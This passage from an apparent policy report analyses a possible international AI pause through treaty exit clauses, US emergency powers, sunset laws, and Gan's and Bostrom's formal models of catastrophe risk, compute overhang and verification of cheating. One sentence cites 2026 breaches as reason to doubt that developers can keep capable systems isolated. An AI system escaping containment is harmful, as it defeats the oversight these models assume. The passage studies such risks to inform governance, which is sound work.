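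| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987, on the ozone layer | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
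| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three | United States gave notice twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year | Nobody has left |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three. Finke also writes that Japan ended the naval treaty after 24 years, but it was in force for just over 13.

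Some treaties don't need exit criteria, such as the ban on biological weapons, which nobody intends to lift. But the Montreal Protocol also has no clause for ending once the ozone layer has recovered, even though recovery is its goal and scientists can measure it. An AI pause is supposed to be temporary, so its drafters would need to include exit criteria, which Finke found in none of these agreements.

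The ozone agreements are a partial precedent for settling part of a treaty later. In 1985, governments were not sure enough of the science to accept specific limits, so the Vienna Convention mostly committed them to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. An AI treaty could instead impose limits first and settle the exit conditions later, which is roughly what Finke recommends. The ozone case shows that governments can agree on missing terms later, but not that they would manage it when those terms determine who may get ahead in AI.

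Leaving out an exit clause would not make an agreement temporary either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a country cannot leave a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A country that can leave under one of these exceptions must give 12 months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes this rule as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who worked on it, had proposed in 1963 that disarmament treaties with no exit clause should continue indefinitely.

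The same convention lets a country leave a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That seems doubtful, because the drafters of such an agreement would foresee the danger.

### Three endings

The Washington Naval Treaty included something close to a pause. With some exceptions, it barred its five members from starting to build capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years from November 1921. It also limited the total size of their fleets, and Japan's allowance of capital ships was three-fifths of Britain's or America's.

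The treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, according to the text reproduced by ibiblio. UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* records that Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Japan did not have to give a reason, but its ambassador said his government wanted to abolish the system of ratios (Saito, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

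US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that the limits still applied for two years and that he was ready to negotiate (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The treaty required a conference within a year of the notice. The powers met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the following month. The conference clause worked as its drafters had intended, but it couldn't save the treaty because Japan objected to the treaty's central bargain.

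The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. Either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect six months later. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from developing protection against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

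The country that wanted to leave also judged whether the events were extraordinary enough, so the condition mainly meant that it had to explain its decision. The treaty had only two members, so it ended when one left.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without either country withdrawing. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. Keeping binding limits after the extension would have required a new agreement, and relations were too poor for the two governments to negotiate one in time.

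All three agreements ended without anyone having to show that the danger they addressed had passed. Japan only had to give notice, the United States had to cite a new threat, and New START expired without any decision. Of the three, expiry is the most worrying model for an AI pause, because a government that wanted to resume could refuse to negotiate and let the pause lapse.

### What notice is for

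A right to leave can make a treaty easier to join, because a government knows it won't be trapped if other members leave or circumstances change. But a member could also prepare in secret and quit suddenly when it suits it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a long notice period makes this less likely and gives the remaining members time to negotiate, adjust their plans or prepare to leave as well.

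Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined the withdrawal notice periods of 86 international agreements. Finke, who recommends four months for an AI treaty, calculated that this would be at the 28th percentile of their sample, so most of the agreements required longer notice. Four months might be too short by the standards of these agreements, but many of them cover subjects that change much more slowly than AI, and a government that is falling behind might still find the wait very long.

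How long a treaty's notice period should be depends on how quickly a departing country could do harm. Under the naval treaty, a member could start building a replacement for a capital ship 17 years after the old one was completed and bring it into service after 20, which implies about three years for construction. A rival would therefore have needed years to launch a new battleship even after the limits ended. An AI developer might finish training a new model within months of its country leaving a treaty, and could start training on the first day if it had spent the notice period preparing. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would require a departing country to disable its large chip clusters before it leaves.

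### How far training runs resemble tests

Seismometers can record a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, even if the country responsible does not cooperate. Data centres emit no comparable signal. Outsiders can tell that the chips are running but not what they are computing. An international halt to training would therefore depend from the start on inspections, the issue that blocked the Geneva test-ban talks.

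The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests because a ban on them could not be reliably verified. A comparable AI agreement would restrict only the largest training runs, but that limit would gradually become less effective as better algorithms let smaller runs produce equally capable systems.

Stockpile stewardship is also a poor precedent for replacing frontier training with safer research. The programme has to keep existing weapons working, which is enough for a country that mainly wants to deter attack. AI companies compete by building better models, so being allowed to maintain their current ones would be worth much less to them.

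The preparations of 1960 and 1961 apply more easily to AI. A halt that covered only training would let companies prepare in much the same way, by buying chips and collecting data. But a large training run takes weeks or months, whereas a nuclear test gives its result at once, so rivals who noticed that a run had started would have some time to respond before the new model existed.

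## Emergency powers and temporary laws

Most of the arms treaties that ended did so because a member wanted to leave. Domestic emergency powers more often outlast the emergency, partly because the official who holds them usually decides when to give them up. The best data come from the United States, where presidents must publish every declaration and renewal of a national emergency.

### National emergencies in the United States

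Congress designed the present system, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, to stop emergencies from lingering. A Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, according to Little on History.com. The act ended all four and set rules for new ones.

A president now declares an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation and publishing it. To use special powers, the president must also name the laws that provide them. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 provisions that grant such powers, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The person using the powers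 can therefore keep them from lapsing by signing one notice a year.

Congress can end an emergency too. At first a majority in both houses was enough, and the president had no veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued, as Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* (2026) noted.

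The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, records what happened to each emergency in its *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The table uses the dates in that document, as updated in June 2026, for the 89 emergencies declared from November 1979 to July 2025.

| Status in June 2026 | Number | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| In force | At least 45 | 11 years so far |
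| Ended by a president | 32 | About 4½ years |
| Lapsed without renewal | 5 | 1 year |
| Ended by Congress | 1 | 3 years |
| No ending or renewal given | 6 | Unknown |

More than half of the US national emergencies in force were over ten years old. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property ten days after the hostage crisis in Tehran began. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, and Trump did so again in November 2025.

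The total number of national emergencies has also grown. In early 2019, 31 were in force, according to Good Morning America's *Here's a list of the 31 national emergencies*. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review, and Trump then declared nine in eight months.

These figures overstate how many crises have become permanent. Most of the emergencies rest on a 1977 law that lets presidents impose economic sanctions only after declaring an emergency. Goitein explains that presidents have long treated this law as an ordinary tool of foreign policy, and Congress has largely accepted this. Sanctions on a hostile government may reasonably last as long as the hostility does.

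The Brennan Center identifies seven emergencies that did not use the sanctions law, and these have a more mixed record. The Hurricane Katrina emergency ended within two months, the 2009 flu pandemic emergency lapsed after a year, and the Covid-19 emergency lasted three years. Trump's first border emergency ended after less than two years, though he declared another when he returned to office. The three still in force concern the attacks of 11 September 2001, ships near Cuba and Russian-linked ships in American ports. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but emergencies declared over a storm or an epidemic may be easier to end because people can see that the event is over.

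Emergency powers seem to be renewed with little thought. In September 2026 Trump extended the 9/11 emergency for a 25th year, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote of the sanctions order issued alongside it that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". Congress is supposed to review each emergency every six months, but Truthout noted that earlier reports had found no evidence that it did so properly.

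Even a lapse can have little effect. A 1995 emergency over Iranian oil technically ended for two months in 2018 because the administration published its renewal late, but the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 1* (2019) listed it as "continued annually". An emergency over the security of the power grid, declared in 2020, lapsed without renewal, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced a new one on the same subject in August 2026.

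### How a sunset clause works

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless the legislature passes it again. The main difference from the National Emergencies Act is that the president cannot extend the law alone.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in whether they expire by default. The difference matters because passing a law is hard. Opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote in both houses and avoid a veto to remove it, while opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that the president or a single house could prevent the repeal of a tax that had no end date.

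An end date also gives people less reason to fight over a law. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to somebody who values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) to that person today. If δ is 0.9, it is worth 10*v*, whereas a three-year law is worth *v* + 0.9*v* + 0.81*v*, or 2.71*v*. The same arithmetic applies to losses, so a company has much less reason to fight a three-year restriction than a permanent one, provided it believes the restriction will end.

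Gersen thought temporary laws were most useful for newly recognised risks. Legislators who act soon after a shock know little and may be frightened. When a temporary law expires, they can vote again using what they have learned, after the fear has had time to fade. He thought this could justify a strong presumption in favour of temporary laws where such biases are likely.

Kysar (2011) disagreed, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers more information or flexibility. A deadline guarantees at most a vote, and legislators can renew a law in an afternoon without studying whether it worked.

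There is little evidence on how often legislatures renew temporary laws. Gersen treated the probability of renewal as unknown and relied mainly on examples, which included both renewal and expiry. Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004 after ten years. It renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it lapse. In Japan, extensions and re-enactments kept temporary laws to help the textile industry in place for 20 years.

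The closest thing to a large trial began in 1976, when American states started passing laws that would close government agencies after a set period unless a review justified keeping them. About half the states passed such laws, but the reviews took a lot of work and the idea soon fell out of favour. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi as concluding that only "trivial regulations" had disappeared, and that legislators would probably have repealed those anyway. Calabresi's conclusion covers many agencies, but it is a judgement and doesn't give the share that were renewed.

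*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) models renewal as depending on the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one expired, and on whether key legislators could accept it. Legislators who dislike a temporary law may still vote to renew it if they think the alternative is worse. A bad temporary law can therefore survive for decades, and legislators may let a good one lapse because they find the permanent law tolerable.

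### The Patriot Act, France and Britain

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them by about three months, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The other two got a new end date. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other gave investigators access to business records. Congress renewed them repeatedly, together with a 2004 provision on suspects who had no known link to a foreign group. In 2015 Congress let all three lapse for a day before reviving them in a law that also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two houses could not agree on a new version and Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never brought them back.

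The deadline helped opponents in 2015, because supporters needed new votes and had to accept reforms to get them. But if Edward Snowden had not revealed the bulk collection two years earlier, legislators would probably have known too little to demand those reforms. Oh's model may explain why the provisions could finally lapse in 2020. Older and narrower powers took their place, and investigators could keep using the expired ones in cases already under way, so supporters lost less than they would have in 2006.

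After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government could declare a state of emergency on its own for only 12 days, and parliament had to approve every extension. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years. On 14 July 2016, President Hollande said it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and within days parliament voted for another six months. Governments have a reason to keep extending an emergency, because ending it exposes them to blame for the next attack and few voters will punish them for waiting a little longer.

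France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a law passed two days earlier had moved milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The law let officials close places of worship, confine suspects to a town and, with a judge's approval, search homes. Several of these powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent. A count of emergencies still in force would exclude France's, so such counts can understate how many emergency powers survive.

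In a much older case, Prime Minister Robert Peel revived Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years to close a budget deficit. Parliament kept extending it. In 1853 William Gladstone, then in charge of the budget, published a plan to abolish the tax by 1860, but the Crimean War began within months and the government needed the money. The tax still expires every 5 April unless Parliament renews it.

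A temporary measure becomes very hard to end once other plans depend on it. Parliament can use the annual vote to change the tax's rates, but the vote no longer really decides whether to have the tax. The tax brings in more than a quarter of the government's tax revenue, and nobody knows how the government would replace that money if it lapsed.

### The ratchet thesis

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, proposed a general theory of cases like these. Higgs divided a crisis into five stages: normality, expansion of government, a peak, retrenchment and a new normality. Retrenchment reverses only part of the expansion, so the government ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis.

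Higgs gave several reasons. Agencies and the people they serve defend new programmes, courts approve powers that later governments can cite as precedents, and the public gets used to them. He cared more about the reach of the government's authority than about its spending. That is sensible, since an emergency power may cost almost nothing, but it makes his thesis hard to test because authority is much harder to measure than spending.

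American spending in the Second World War gives him limited support. Federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to between 11% and 12% in 1948. But the government kept a wartime system for deducting income tax from wages, and many more people paid the tax than before the war. This made it easier to pay for the Cold War and new social programmes later.

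Federal spending followed a similar pattern during Covid-19, rising from about 21% of the economy in 2019 to 31% in 2020, and it was still around 23% in 2024. An ageing population and higher interest payments account for some of the difference, so it is uncertain how much of the increase, if any, is a lasting effect of the emergency.

Two comparisons weaken the case that crises are the main reason governments grow. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world. Higgs himself examined the American depression of the 1890s, when the federal government mostly refused to intervene. He concluded that a crisis expands government only if people already believe government should act.

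Pandemic restrictions are the clearest recent evidence that very broad powers can end. By the end of 2022, most of the more than 180 countries in Oxford University's tracker of government responses had lifted their stay-at-home orders and closures. England ended its last domestic restrictions in February 2022. A month later, most of the remaining temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired under a two-year sunset clause.

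*After the sunset*, an article on temporary laws, argues that even after such laws expire, they can continue to change behaviour that never depended on enforcement. People may keep habits or equipment they acquired while a rule was in force. This is much less worrying than a power that remains in force, since nobody can be punished for giving up the habit.

The ratchet thesis seems right about many individual powers but too strong as a general rule. The wartime and pandemic figures suggest that spending falls substantially after a crisis, while the French and American security laws suggest that legal powers are harder to reverse. The spending data cover only one country in two crises, and the evidence on legal powers comes mostly from single cases.

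### Which measures ended

Measures were more likely to end if they burdened ordinary people every day. Lockdowns kept voters from their work and families, so governments had a strong reason to lift them. American sanctions mainly hurt foreigners, and few voters would notice if an emergency over Belarus continued. The Oxford data and the Brennan Center's counts fit this explanation but do not prove it. Lockdowns also ended because vaccines and earlier infections had made the virus less dangerous, and sanctions have no equivalent to this.

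An organised group with something to lose can have the same effect even if most people are indifferent. Britain had introduced an earlier income tax to pay for the wars against France. When the government tried to keep it at half the rate after Waterloo, merchants and landowners sent Parliament hundreds of petitions. In March 1816 the House of Commons rejected the tax by 238 votes to 201. The tax had been due to end with the war, so its opponents had to win only one vote.

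American importers had similar success in court. In 2025 Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency and used the sanctions law to impose tariffs on nearly every country. Importers sued, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise tariffs. Trump ended these tariffs the same day, but he renewed the emergency a month later. The ruling limited what he could do under the law but left him free to decide whether there was an emergency.

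These are only two cases, and neither group would have succeeded without an independent body to appeal to. The wider record suggests that such a body is not enough. Congress ended only one of the 89 national emergencies, the one for Covid-19, and President Biden signed that resolution a month before the date he had already announced for ending the emergency. France's parliament approved every extension the government requested.

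Automatic expiry has a similarly weak record when the person using the power can renew it. Only five American emergencies ended by expiring, and one of those had already been replaced by another emergency protecting the same property. This is the best-supported finding here because it rests on nearly half a century of declarations, but it covers only one country, and most of the cases concern sanctions.

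Automatic expiry seems to work better when someone other than the person holding the power must act to extend it. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that allowed this for 30 days unless Congress extended it. As the deadline approached, he threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein points out that none of the 137 emergency powers would have let him keep it. Congress did not extend the takeover, and it ended in September. Trump was renewing dozens of national emergencies that year, so the takeover probably ended more because of the rules than because he was willing to give up power.

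Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, and others want Congress to limit the president's emergency powers. Several bills since 2019 would have ended a national emergency after about 30 days unless both houses approved it. Sanctions might have needed an exception, because Congress would otherwise have had to vote on dozens of them, probably with as little thought as presidents now give to their annual renewal notices.

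## Models of how long a pause can hold and what it gains

The computing power available to anyone who wanted to break an AI pause would keep growing during the pause, which has few parallels in past moratoria. Formal models can show how much this matters under given assumptions. The most detailed model here of a pause between two rival countries is in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took several of his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose most of the others himself. He calls the calibration illustrative, so his months and percentages are consequences of those inputs, not forecasts.

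### The danger of having a system and the danger of building the next one

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over this period, a capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1. At full speed this takes 18 months. Better AI speeds up the research, so F reaches one-half only after about 15 months.

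The model has two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, so it builds up with every month that passes. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it builds up with every gain in capability. The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Gan combines the two in one formula:

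λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

- λ is the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet.
- h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, before any safety research.
- k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, also before any safety research.
- v is the speed at which capability is rising.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is about 2.718.

A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%.

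During a pause v is zero, so the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard remains because the existing system is still there. If safety research continues, S keeps rising and lowers both hazards at every later level of capability. In the calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

A pause therefore adds some danger while it lasts and removes some from the period afterwards. Suppose safety knowledge grows by σ a month, the state hazard is h a month when the pause begins, and H is the total hazard that would have followed without a pause. If development later resumes along the same path, a pause of L months leaves a total of

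(h/σ) × (1 − e^(−σL)) + H × e^(−σL)

The first part is the danger during the pause, and the second is the danger that remains afterwards. The total falls as L grows if H is larger than h/σ, and rises if H is smaller. That is presumably why Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), found that a leader's best single pause was either none or one that used up its whole lead.

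This comparison depends heavily on when the pause starts. Gan's parameters imply a state hazard of about 0.0024 a month at the start of the takeoff period. Even an endless pause at that point would add less than 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, compared with the 1.39 still to come at full speed. When F reaches 0.9, the implied state hazard is about 0.37 a month and only about 0.31 is still to come at full speed, so a pause would do more harm than good. In the main calibration, the best time for a leader to pause alone is the very beginning, but if the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time is month 14.8.

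This is a problem for the "surgical" pause debated in 2023, which would start just before AI became dangerous. A developer that waited slightly too long would be pausing with a very dangerous system already in use. But the result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that state hazard makes up half of the total, and a developer that could isolate the system properly would face much less state hazard.

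### Overhang

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. A 24-month pause contains four doublings, so developers would restart with 16 times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. He also assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so that capacity would be four times as large.

With that capacity, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months takes about six and a half. Counting the pause, it ends after about 30 months instead of 18, so the overhang cancels nearly half of the delay the pause would otherwise have caused.

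In Gan's formula, this rush is less dangerous than critics of a pause fear. The step hazard depends on how much capability developers gain, not on how fast they gain it, and a quick rise also means fewer months at each level. The main drawback is that safety researchers have less time to learn. But Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a sudden advance would also deprive people of the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. To include that danger, the formula would need a k that rises with speed, and it is hard to say by how much.

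History gives some reason to doubt that large jumps are common. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress while hardware kept improving, and looked for similar cases in other technologies. Heninger's short answer was "No". In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, the closest case was land speed records, but the gain did not last and few people had put much effort into them. The US navy between the world wars might be another, though the size of a navy depends more on international tensions than on technology.

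This is useful evidence that a jump is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about AI because few technologies depend on an input that improves as quickly as computer chips. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 are arguably a counterexample, although mainly untested designs had built up by then. The size of an AI overhang is also uncertain because a long pause might reduce investment in chips. Gan acknowledges this but keeps the growth of computing power fixed.

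### How long a leader can stop alone

In Gan's calibration, if the leading country halts and a rival six months behind does not, the rival needs 12 months to catch up.

The reason is that the rival makes much of its progress by using knowledge that spreads from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes about 10.6% of whatever gap remains. This is a lot while the gap is wide and very little when it is nearly closed, so the rival has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If the rival's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

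T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the rival's own research when the leader stops. T is twice the original lead when u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies roughly 80% of the rival's progress. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the share is 81%.

However, Gan took the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lag as inputs from the AI Futures Project, then calculated the diffusion share that would make them consistent. With the same catch-up time, a lag of eight months would imply a share of 58%, and a lag of four months would imply 94%. Nobody has measured the share directly, so a government should be cautious about planning on having a year.

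A rival with more computing power needs less help from diffusion. A rival that kept pace six months behind the leader entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind in capability, it would need only 4.4 months, because it would have more computing power than the leader had when making the same progress. A leader that overestimated its advantage in chips could therefore lose its lead less than halfway through a 12-month pause.

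In the main calibration, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of a catastrophe in either country from 80% to 29% if the leader moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. If the leader gives all of that computing power to customers instead, the probability falls only to 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research rather than the delay.

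These figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the top of the index, perhaps because it can then defend the world against the other country's AI. If the other country's development continues and remains dangerous, the 12-month pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. This assumption affects the results more than almost any other, and Gan doesn't present it as a finding.

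Slowing down can be worse than racing. In one of Gan's cases, a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are already very capable, and gives the rival time to develop equally dangerous ones.

A year may also be too short. In one scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a leader that paused immediately would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep the monthly risk under a chosen ceiling after resuming, but its lead allowed only 12 months.

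### How long two countries can stop together

A mutual pause removes that limit, as long as neither country cheats. Gan calculates a 7% probability of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3% after 36 months. If the danger continues after the first country reaches the top, the 24-month figure is 79%.

Whether the pause holds depends on the response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it loses its position. For a leader worried about the follower, this is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply, because a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and closes the same capability gap sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would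 be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

Gan uses a game to work out when the two countries would still find the agreement worthwhile:

1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, m, measured in expected discoveries per month. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then decides whether to comply or cheat.
3. If only one cheats, inspectors discover it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw).
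4. After a discovery in time, the other country can restart its own programme. Without one, the cheat gets ahead.

Before subtracting the cost of monitoring, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the cheating is discovered in time, the country that cheated gets 1.0.

Successful cheating is therefore worth 2.2 more than racing, and mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more. Cheating stops being attractive if the chance of escaping discovery is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. This requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, an average of one discovery every 31 months (0.032 a month) is enough.

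Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. The shortest window in which that much monitoring deters cheating is 0.383/0.056, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds to it.

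| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power | Never |
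| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Game uses the scenario's own catastrophe risks | 10.4, starting only in month 6.1 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes compliance safer and so more valuable, which also makes cheating less tempting. Reducing the cost of monitoring works more directly. Halving that cost would let an agreement begin even if the follower had as much computing power as the leader.

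Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, so month 18.9 is less than a third of the way through. The figure of 31.8 months depends partly on the example's 36-month pause, because by month 31.8 the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. A longer pause would not raise the figure much, since catch-up time has already fallen to 4.2 months by then and the agreement needs about 3.5 even with cheap monitoring.

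A five-year pause would therefore need either slower growth in usable computing power or monitoring that became steadily cheaper or faster. In Gan's model, the production limits that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows could stop the window from shrinking if they also covered hidden chips. Better algorithms developed in secret could still shorten the window.

The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values he assigns to national survival and strategic control. When he replaces the game's risks with those of his own scenario, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would keep waiting even after discovering that the follower had cheated. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower until safety research has made a race less deadly. If the risk of catastrophe is much lower,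 cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

The game also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the top of the index first after restarting. If only the final result mattered, this kind of cheating would be much less of a threat. On the other hand, the price of monitoring doesn't include the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, which could make governments less willing to accept monitoring.

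Even under an agreement that passes Gan's test, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success at the minimum level of monitoring. The test also shows only that both countries could choose to comply. Both countries racing remains a stable outcome, because neither would want to stop if it expected the other to continue.

### When waiting costs lives

Gan's catastrophe probabilities don't include deaths from other causes while development is paused. Bostrom focuses on those deaths. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that successful superintelligence could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

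If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. Here 1,400 and 40 are the years people could expect to have left with and without superintelligence. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

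People can also wait for the risk to fall. If they value every year of life equally, Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

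The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best delay before launch depends heavily on the initial risk and how fast it falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and 9.4 years for one of 50%. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little and immediate launch is best. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate.

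Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers had a finished system to study. When his model includes this assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is better than setting any fixed date.

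This conflicts with Gan's main calibration, in which an early pause does best. In Bostrom's basic model, keeping a finished system undeployed adds no danger, whereas Gan's state hazard is highest at that stage. The disagreement is partly about whether developers can isolate a very capable system while they study it, and the breaches of 2026 are a reason to doubt that they can. Bostrom accepts that the pause should be shorter if such systems make the world more dangerous before deployment.

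The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less reason to wait than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the delay.

These calculations exclude people who haven't been born yet. Including them could reverse the conclusion, because extinction would prevent all future lives, and Bostrom notes that his own 2003 paper allowed for very long delays on those grounds. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* describes the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would nevertheless quote it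 in favour of speed. The reply was that counting only existing people is one part of a more complex view and not a position to endorse on its own. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means the 97% threshold cannot settle what governments should do.

The same difference in values could affect who presses ahead. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who cared about their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then lead such people to launch sooner, which would cancel some of the techniques' benefit.

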